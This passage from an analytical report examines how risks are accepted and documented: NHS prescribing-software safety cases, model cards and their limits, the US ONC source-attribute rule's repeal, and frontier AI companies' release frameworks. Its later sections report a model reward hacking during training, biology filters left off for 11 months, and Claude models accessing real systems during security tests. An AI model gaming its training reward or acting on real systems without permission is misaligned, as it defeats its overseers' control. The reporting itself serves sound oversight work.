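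The doctor had worked out the right dose, but the software did not let him select a suitable menu entry. He chose the adult entry instead, meaning to change 15,000 to 1,500, but did not make the change. Nobody had entered the girl's weight, so the built-in dose calculator would not have worked, and the hospital had not set up an alert for an overdose of dalteparin. A pharmacist approved the order. Several nurses thought the dose looked high, but a comment in the record, "as per discussion with haematology", reassured them, although the dose discussed with the specialists was the correct one.

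HSIB read the safety case for an earlier release of the software. The maker had written that the release, if used as specified, contained no hazards that posed an unacceptable risk to patients. It had also told customers to test their own setup, for example by checking that each group of users, such as children's staff, saw the right list of medicines. The maker had come close to describing the hazard that would injure the girl, and had left the hospital to deal with it.

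The hospital had assessed the software's safety when it introduced it for adults in 2012. In May 2019 it extended the software to a children's heart ward, and HSIB could not establish whether anyone carried out a new assessment. Elsewhere, one trust had only the maker's original safety case for adult prescribing, and several offered a list of risks when HSIB asked for a safety case.

The hospital should have tested the menu, but the maker's division of labor was not entirely fair. Another trust with the same software told HSIB that it could not safely separate the adult and children's lists, because the search screen showed them together. The trust had stopped using the lists for children and set up fixed prescribing protocols instead. A maker can reasonably ask a customer to handle a hazard that comes from the customer's choices, but if its own screen design contributes to the hazard, it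 should try to fix the design first.

The investigation had a limited effect. In 2022 HSIB recommended that the Care Quality Commission consider including compliance with DCB0160 in its assessments. Four years later HSSIB made a similar recommendation, because the commission had abandoned the framework it was developing in 2022. HSSIB quotes a committee of pediatric and pharmacy specialists that wrote that, for prescribers and patients, "nothing has materially changed" since the first report.

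### What a maker can know about local use

Several makers of prescribing software told HSSIB that their responsibility for safety ends when a hospital configures the product. Some safety cases formalize this handover. PRSB's *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, for a national standard on referral letters, has a section headed "Hazards transferred to implementation". Such a section is useful if the customer reads it and copies each hazard into its own log. Otherwise the maker has taken the hazard off its list and no one else has recorded it.

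An NHS testing program found that the same maker's prescribing software caught dangerous orders much better at some hospitals than at others, and that the local setup had more influence than the maker's design. Even a perfect safety case from the maker would therefore leave out much of the risk.

An AI scribe has the same problem even if nobody changes a setting, because its error rate depends on who is talking. Suppose a maker finds serious errors in 5% of notes when the patient speaks English as a second language and in 1% of other notes (these figures are invented). If 10% of the patients in its trial were second-language speakers, the maker would truthfully report an overall rate of 1.4%. At a practice where they make up 60% of patients, the rate would be 3.4%, more than twice as high.

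The maker could solve much of this by publishing the 5% and the 1% separately, so that each practice could work out its own rate. But like the vendor of the discharge summary tool, it cannot know how carefully doctors read the drafts, or whether they paste notes into the wrong patient's record because the scribe does not connect to their system. Only the practice can find that out, by checking a sample of its own notes against recordings. The maker should therefore state in its safety case the conditions under which its figures hold, and the practice should show in its own safety case whether it meets them.

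In practice, trusts often don't get the maker's half. Trust staff told HSSIB that some makers would not share safety documents before the trust signed a contract, when it could still have declined the product. After an upgrade, some sent a note of the changes instead of a new safety case. This is a particular problem for AI scribes, because a new model can make different mistakes while the screen looks the same.

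In civil aviation, by contrast, an aircraft's manufacturer must approve every change to its safety-critical software, including safety-related settings. Applying that rule to every software setting in every hospital would slow down useful changes and might discourage makers from offering any choice of settings. The rule would be more manageable for a short list of dangerous changes, such as using adult software for children or letting an AI scribe suggest treatments. The hospital would still write its own safety case, but the maker would have to approve the change before any patient was exposed to it.

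## Model cards

In a model card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations for anyone who might want the model. Model cards are shorter and have a wider audience than the safety cases that makers of hospital software write for customers they know. Hundreds of thousands of cards are public, so researchers can count what developers include in them. It is harder to find out whether cards affect which models people choose. When the US government proposed ending its card requirement for health records software, it cited a lack of evidence that people read the cards.

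### The 2019 proposal

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers often released models with little information about how well they worked or for whom, and a single accuracy figure could hide a serious failure. Suppose a program that detects smiles in photographs is right 95% of the time. If a tenth of the test photographs show older people, the program could be right 98% of the time for everyone else and only 68% of the time for them.

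Mitchell and her colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions, such as lighting. A full card in their format has nine sections. The first two identify the model, its developer, its intended uses and the uses the developer rules out. The next five cover the factors that might affect performance, the performance measures, the test data, the training data, and the results for each group. The last two cover ethical considerations and any remaining caveats and advice.

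*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model cards to nutrition labels on food and the datasheets that come with electronic parts. A chip's datasheet gives its maximum operating temperature, but the engineer who mounts the chip next to a car engine has to decide whether that is high enough. Similarly, whoever uses a model has to decide whether the model described in the card is suitable for their purpose.

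### What the deployer still has to decide

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool has an unusually good card (the figures are invented):

| Line in the card | Decision left to the hospital |
|---|---|
| Catches 80% of sepsis cases | Whether missing the other 20% is tolerable, and who has the authority to say so |
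| Raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis | Whether the nurses can respond to that many |
| Tested on adults at three city hospitals | Whether to switch it on in the maternity ward |
| Not a substitute for clinical judgment | How staff will watch the patients it does not flag |

The right answers depend on the hospital. If it admits 10,000 patients a year and 5% develop sepsis, the tool will catch 400 cases, miss 100 and raise 950 false alarms. At a hospital of the same size where only 1% develop sepsis, it will catch 80, miss 20 and raise 990 false alarms. Nurses would get about two false alarms for each real one at the first hospital and about twelve at the second. The card is accurate for both hospitals, but the first could reasonably accept the tool and the second refuse it.

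A card in Mitchell's format names the developer but has no fields for who accepted the limitations, for what use, why, or when the acceptance expires. The developer could not fill in these fields, because each deployer makes its own decision. Of the five questions for judging a record, a card can mainly help answer whether the risk is specific. A hospital that files the vendor's card and writes nothing of its own can later prove that it received the warnings, but not that anyone considered them.

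### What developers put in their cards

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. Liang and colleagues examined the 74,970 models on the site as of October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched each card for keywords to identify which topics had a section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
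|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Few developers explained where their model fails, though most explained how they had trained it. The share of model cards with a training section was rising, while the share with a limitations section was falling. Popular models had better cards, but 61 of the top 100 still had no limitations section.

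Some of the existing sections contained little that a deployer could use. Among the top 100, about nine in ten limitations sections included a disclaimer. Liang and colleagues think developers add these because anyone can download a model from the site and use it. A hospital can act on a warning that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" because it rules out a particular use. But a company can't tell from the phrase "not intended for production" what would go wrong if it used the model anyway, and the phrase mainly shifts the blame to the company.

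In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a July 2024 snapshot of the site, when 461,181 models had cards. They searched for a wider range of headings, including bias, misuse and ethical considerations, and still found a risk-related section in only 14% of cards. Of the 64,116 cards with such a section, 96% had copied it word for word from another card, leaving only 2,672 different texts.

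Some of the copying is defensible, even when the same text appears on 24 models, because many models on the site are modified versions of others. Rao and colleagues note that DistilBERT, a smaller language model derived from BERT, has similar biases about gender and race. A developer who repeats the parent model's warnings in such a case gives accurate information. But the copied text can't cover any faults that the modification introduced, which only this developer is in a position to report.

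*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025), a smaller survey, gives a more favorable picture. It graded 100 Hugging Face cards on whether they covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and its test scores. About 65% addressed safety testing, and about 60% addressed bias and uses to avoid, though often superficially.

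These figures do not show that cards improved after 2022. The sample was tiny and deliberately covered a wide range of models, whereas Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those for hobby projects. The methods also differed, and a keyword search can miss a limitation that appears under an unexpected heading. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information.

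The same researchers built an automated grader and applied it to 50 models from large and small developers. For each topic, the grader searched public documents, and three language models voted on how fully the developer had covered it. The largest gap was in testing for deceptive behavior, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety. The grading cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to repeat it every week. However, the grader measures only whether developers wrote something detailed, so a developer could earn full marks for a detailed account of a badly designed test.

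Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers rarely updated their documents after changing a model. Liang and colleagues had listed easy updating as one of the format's advantages over academic papers. A deployer who accepted a model based on its card may therefore be running a version the card does not describe.

### An experiment with fuller cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects a model's popularity. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and each took 40 minutes to write, which is enough time to gather what is already known about a model but not to test it.

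The researchers uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they had not edited. Subtracting the second group's change in downloads from the first's removes the effect of anything that influenced all the models.

In the second batch, average weekly downloads rose by 29% for models with new cards (margin of error about 11% to 48%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose about equally for models with new cards (2.2%) and those without (2.4%). The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that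 happened to become popular that month could account for much of the rise.

Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that people were making better decisions. Suppose 1,000 people a week download a model, and 200 of them plan to use it for something it does badly. An honest card that led all 200 not to download it would cut downloads by 20%, while a flattering card that attracted 290 more people, some of them also with unsuitable plans, would raise downloads by 29%. A download is also only the start of a decision, since a developer may try a model for an afternoon and then delete it.

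Knowing whether model cards increase downloads would still be useful, because an increase would give developers a selfish reason to write them. But it would reward developers for writing cards that attract users, and a frank limitations section may put them off.

### Drafting the risk section automatically

Hugging Face's own research found that developers consider the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to write a first draft for them. The developer supplies a description of the model, and the software then works through five steps:

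1. It finds the most similar models among the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections, and similar cases among 649 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the risks from those sources as short phrases that each begin with a verb, and drops or adapts those that don't fit the new model.
3. A second program proposes four realistic uses of the model, and RiskRAG matches each risk to the uses it could affect.
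4. It collects safeguards from similar cards and attaches them to the risks.
5. It ranks the risks, putting those that affect several uses or have already caused real harm near the top.

To check the drafts, the researchers ran the first stages of the process on popular models that already had careful cards. With their preferred settings, RiskRAG found 75% of the risks in the original cards, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched one of those. At those rates, it would retrieve about 30 risks for a card that lists 8, and 6 would match. The other 24 would not necessarily be wrong. The researchers reviewed ten models by hand and judged most of the additional risks relevant, and the software's later steps are meant to remove poor matches. Some of the unmatched risks were also the same risk in different words.

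This is better than a blank section, which 86% of cards have. RiskRAG can also distinguish between models of the same type. According to Rao and colleagues, it gives different warnings for an image generator trained on pornography and one trained on safe pictures. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it warned of worse performance on resized images, which a deployer could check in an hour.

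Other phrases in the drafts are much vaguer. For example, "Undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions" could describe almost any chatbot. RiskRAG never runs the model, so it cannot estimate how often a failure occurs or find one that no similar model has had. Its drafts are likely to be longer than developers' own and more specific about uses, but not necessarily about the model itself.

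Liang and colleagues found that model-building software had written about 85% of the environmental impact sections in their survey. This older kind of automatic text had identical wording from card to card, but it was useful because the software tracked each model's carbon emissions. RiskRAG's drafts would be useful in the same way if the developer tested the model for each risk, added the failure rate, and deleted the risks that never appeared. If the developer publishes the draft unread, the text is still boilerplate, even though it looks specific to the model.

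If software drafts the model card, developers who would have thought hard about their model's limits may think less about them. Students who had to write reasons for accepting AI advice accepted bad advice less often, even when their reasons were poor, so some of the benefit seems to come from the effort of writing. Most developers now write nothing, so a draft probably does more good than harm, but a company that already writes careful cards has less to gain.

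### How people used the cards in studies

Before building RiskRAG, Rao and colleagues interviewed 16 AI developers, each of whom brought the card of a model they had used in the previous six months. One predicted that "few people will read through like a whole text section" about risks. Others wanted examples of real applications, a ranking of the risks and advice on what to do about them. The researchers also cite earlier work by Crisan and colleagues that found developers considered the risk sections of cards ambiguous and too general. These interviews explain why people might ignore cards, though developers may not read cards at work the way they say they do.

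The researchers then asked 50 developers to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Each developer used either the risk sections of the model's original card or a RiskRAG report. Afterward, they rated both kinds of document, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, they rated its coverage of risks at 4.46, against 3.40 for the original cards, and the clarity of its advice on safeguards at 4.08, against 3.08. RiskRAG also scored higher on relevance to the task, 4.27 to 4.04, but the difference was not statistically significant. Relevance improved the least, even though RiskRAG's designers had set out to link risks to particular uses.

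In a second, more realistic study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company, once for describing photographs and once for subtitling speech. They first chose using short descriptions. They then read about a past failure of a similar system, read either the original risk sections or RiskRAG reports for both models, and could change their choices.

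Among the developers, 76% switched models after reading the original cards and 82% after reading RiskRAG reports, or about 29 and 31 people. These rates suggest that risk information changes decisions, even in an ordinary card. However, everyone had also just read about a failure, and no group read about the failure alone, so the switching can't all be attributed to the cards. Switching is also easier in an online study than at a company that may already have built a product around its first choice.

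Developers and designers explained their choices better with RiskRAG, according to three raters who counted the risks and safeguards in each explanation and judged its reasoning. Media professionals improved too, but not significantly. Part of the gain may come from reading a longer list of risks, which gives people more to mention. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of document. The researchers interpret this as healthy caution, and some participants did write more carefully about what they would test. It could also be confusion, as one developer called the report's risk chart "a bit of a struggle" at first.

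The study could not show whether anyone chose better, because the researchers deliberately paired models with similar strengths so that neither was the right answer. A future study could offer two models, one with a serious flaw for the task, such as poor accuracy on regional accents, that is mentioned only in its card. Researchers could then count how many people reject that model when given a full card, a RiskRAG draft, a copied disclaimer or no card. This would measure the quality of decisions directly, unlike downloads or preference ratings.

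### The US rule for health records software

The largest attempt to make model cards compulsory in US healthcare came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies electronic health records software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. A 2021 survey cited by ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, found that 96% of hospitals had it, so a certification requirement reaches nearly all of them.

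In late 2023 ONC adopted a rule on predictive tools in certified software, such as sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users of each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. The list covers most of what Mitchell and her colleagues wanted, and ONC called it a "model card".

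Like other cards, it recorded what the developer disclosed, not what the hospital decided. The information could still have mattered to a hospital choosing a tool. In its objection to the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used program that selected patients for extra care. The program used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how sick the patient was. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the program underestimated their needs. A buyer who read on a card that the program predicted costs could have asked why, but a nurse looking at one patient's score would not have known to ask.

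ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published the month before the requirement began, encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, on December 29, 2025, ONC published a proposal to withdraw the requirement. Its summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes a plan to remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven, including one revision to "fully remove" the model cards.

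### Whether clinicians used the information

The California Department of Justice quotes and disputes ONC's four main reasons for removing the cards. ONC said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and that the savings and other benefits it had expected had not appeared. It also said that other healthcare technology companies did not have to supply cards, which made oversight inconsistent, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing developers' work.

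On the first point, ONC went further and said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever looked at a source attribute. Its doubts about doctors and nurses are plausible, because hospital doctors who override dozens of alerts per patient with a stock phrase are unlikely to open a page with 31 fields about the software behind each alert.

The absence of public evidence is much weaker support for the claim about administrators, because it could mean either that nobody read the cards or that nobody had checked whether anyone did. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital might choose a predictive tool once in several years. A purchasing committee that read a card once could affect the care of every later patient while adding very little to a count of page views. ONC could have asked software developers how often users opened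 the attributes, and hospitals whether the information had led them to reject a tool, change its settings or keep it off a ward.

California's evidence has gaps too. Its attorney general began an inquiry into hospital algorithms in August 2022. Many of the hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased. They also said vendors kept important information secret. The attorney general's letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. Respondents could easily give that rating whether or not they would use the information. The evidence shows that hospitals lacked information and wanted it, but not that they used the source attributes once they had them.

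The letter's best argument is that cards clinicians find hard to use should be rewritten before anyone considers abolishing them. ONC could have kept a shorter card with the few fields a purchasing committee needs most, such as the intended patients, the results for each group and the known failures, and required the developer to send it before the sale. ONC's complaint about uneven coverage is as much a reason to extend the rule to other companies as to repeal it.

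A card may also help after something goes wrong, even if nobody read it beforehand. The California letter mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer that had made false claims to providers about its products. Investigators can pursue such cases without a card, but a required field for known risks would give them a written statement to compare with the developer's test results. ONC does not address this use in its argument about readership. The card would need to be accurate for this purpose, even if few people read it.

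### The repeal

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (August 2026) described the requirement as the first federal transparency rule for predictive AI in certified health records, and criticized the government for weakening oversight. ONC finalized the repeal on October 26. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes 14 criteria and revises seven. ONC therefore dropped 20 of the 34 removals it first proposed, but Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it still eliminated the model cards. The developers' duty to manage the tools' risks was apparently removed too. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it gives little idea of what the cards cost.

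The EHR Association (2026), the software developers' trade group, welcomed the rule in general terms without mentioning the cards. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The card requirement will have lasted about two years, too short a time to learn much about whether it worked.

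From then on, a US hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it. Some already get cards voluntarily, since the Coalition for Health AI had introduced its own version in 36 health systems by 2025. Large systems can probably insist on a card, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. In England, some software makers would not show hospital trusts their safety documents until the trusts had signed a contract. A hospital should ask for the card while it can still choose another product, and the contract should require an updated card whenever the developer changes the model. The person who approves the tool should then write down which of its limitations the hospital is accepting, for which patients and why.

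## Release decisions at frontier AI companies

A developer decides whether to release a model at all, whereas a hospital can only accept or refuse the model it is offered. The feared harms from frontier models, the most capable ones, include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Most of the people who would suffer these harms are not customers. The largest developers have each published a framework, a policy on how the company will look for such dangers and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. With most releases they also publish a system card, which covers the model's safety tests and safeguards at much greater length than a model card.

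### Who prepares the case and who decides

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft also build frontier models. The table's rows for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are based on the frameworks those companies published in 2025. The Anthropic row is based partly on InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a machine-written summary of the company's documents.

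| Company | Evidence and advice | Final decision | Standard for the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subject-matter experts write up the findings, and colleagues comment | Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports rate it in words such as "very low" |
| OpenAI | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a person he designates, with oversight from a board committee | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |
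| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case for each dangerous capability level the model has reached | A corporate governance body | The risk of severe harm is at an acceptable level |
| Microsoft | Staff assess the model before and after safeguards and make a case for deployment | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Low or medium, with benefits that outweigh what remains |

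OpenAI identifies the risk owner most clearly, because its framework lists accepting residual risk among the chief executive's duties. But a chief executive also answers for revenue and release dates, which creates a conflict of interest like the one NASA's managers had. Google DeepMind gives the decision to a group, so an investigator would have to find out which members agreed and why.

Microsoft is the most explicit about benefits. Staff who recommend deployment must argue that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. The benefits go mainly to Microsoft and its customers, while people outside that group bear much of the risk. A risk that Microsoft accepts under this test may therefore not be acceptable to everyone else.

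Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report weighs benefits for the company as a whole, in a section on "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company". If the company does more good than harm by competing at the frontier, that is a reason to release almost any model it builds, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release a particular one.

### Published reports and internal records

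Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months in addition to its system cards, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These documents give the company's conclusions and much of the evidence. The internal record of a decision would also include drafts, objections, rejected options and the final approval, but companies mostly keep this record private.

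Outside reviewers see a little more than the public does. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February report, Anthropic gave it an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. For an April report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and to technical staff more broadly, and planned to show them to some external reviewers. It asked all of them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them.

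Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set a useful precedent in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by publishing an internal review by two colleagues and another review by METR. Outsiders could read what people inside the company thought of the report's argument. Signed internal reviews contain few details that would help an attacker, so other companies could publish them with little security risk.

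Companies rarely disclose whether a review stopped or delayed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some of the best public evidence. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. In April, it froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after repairs. Anthropic chose what to disclose, so these examples don't show how often staff raised a concern and were overruled.

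### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can see why it lost points.

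Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75%.

Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive whose job is to manage risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. A company that scored zero for the risk executive may still have someone who decides, as OpenAI does with its chief executive. But most of the frameworks left unclear who had the final say or could veto a release.

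The companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company's relative risk rising. Shuttle managers made a similar mistake when they judged each flight's damage against the previous flight's.

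Stelling and her colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. That seems right, though their scores have limits. They graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and mainly checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos was also one of the graders. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score is out of date.

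### What the law requires in writing

Three sets of rules now require or encourage large developers to put their reasoning on paper:

| Rules | Main documents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework that also covers internal use, and a public report with each new frontier model | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027 |
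| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office, including why the remaining risk is acceptable | Voluntary, but signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026 |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a risk acceptance record because it asks companies for reasons, but the full report goes to regulators rather than the public. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. A company that says only that it "may consider" pausing could hardly break that commitment, unlike one that promised to pause under stated conditions. The penalty therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, unless regulators also insist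 on specific commitments.

California's deadline addresses the existing practice of releasing models before publishing their model cards. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model and that the release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. People who chose either model in its first weeks did so without its card. Google's "experimental" label postponed the paperwork while people were already using the model, much as "pilot" did at Homeland Security.

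### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic released one new model in two forms on November 9, 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is for organizations Anthropic has approved. The model's potential to help someone make a weapon therefore matters most for Mythos 5.2.

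Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the previous model, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the extremely specialized expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

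Much of the public evidence came from exercises in which people worked on scientific problems with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results:

| Result | Points toward the threshold? |
|---|---|
| 13 of 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | Yes |
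| Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | No |
| The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered | No |

Anthropic reasoned that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computations but lacked an expert's judgment. That is a sensible reading if CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, because a team with this model would save a lot of time but still need someone who could tell a good plan from a bad one.

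The evidence is less reassuring about how close the model was. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, more than seven times the 16 hours in the participants' answers, and the estimate had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5. The teams also reported serious practical problems, some of them caused by the software around the model. Better software might therefore raise the scores without a new model, so such a change ought to trigger another review. The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed.

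Anthropic had made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some stated uncertainty, in its *System Card* (2026). MCNAIR criticized that decision for depending mostly on labor-intensive exercises. Its reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 more recent than one from May. Relying on these exercises is a practical problem as well as a scientific one, because a company that releases models ten weeks apart, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, has little time to recruit experts, run long exercises and have other experts grade the results.

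Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. He objected that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have counted as crossing it, and wrote of a future leap in ability, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Anthropic could answer the first objection by committing to a rule before the next exercise. A hypothetical rule would treat the threshold as crossed if any two reports scored 6 or more out of 10 for feasibility. Experts might dispute the number, but they could check whether the company had followed the rule.

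Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the new wording covered only whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise" and left out other ways it might help. A narrower definition is easier to test, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for it. But a reader comparing reports from different months cannot tell whether a model falls below the threshold only because the threshold changed. Anthropic could resolve this by judging the next model against both wordings and publishing both results.

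Another decision that summer came with a figure for its benefit but not for its risk. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. The company kept its ban on work such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure measures convenience for legitimate users. To judge the residual risk, a reader would need to know how many dangerous requests got through the filters before and after the change.

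### Reviews that changed a document

An outside review can test a company's reasoning without changing its decision. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

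METR found several faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 could have picked it while believing the chance was 40%. Employees learned from the title and opening lines that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic followed up only with the five employees who first gave a more worrying answer. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

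METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based its view of the risk largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, during months of public use, that the model was automating a risky field of science. It expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the 16th employee, and the rating stayed the same. METR sent its final review on April 27, after the model had been in public use for months, so its findings could not have affected the release. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR wants companies that review its future reports to be able to redact them but not veto them.

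According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic found that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on traffic from contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges. This internal discovery led it to downgrade in August the verdict it had reached in February. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on biological weapons. Even if it had, reviewers who only read a company's argument may miss a disabled safeguard. To find one reliably, they would have to send test requests through every route by which people reach the model.

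The ratings are also weakened by their imprecise wording. In October 2025, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated it very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card for Mythos 5 then gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the published summary on June 25. By September, the rating had risen to "low". The June error was probably clerical, but it shows how imprecise the terms are. Someone would have been more likely to notice it if the summary had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the later section at 0.1%.

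### Actions on real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude models had acted on real computer systems without permission. Readers can check the company's earlier documents to see whether it had recorded and accepted this risk or had missed it.

The most serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network. Anthropic switches off some safeguards for these tests so that evaluators can see what the model can do. On July 30 the company reported three incidents in which models had accessed real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

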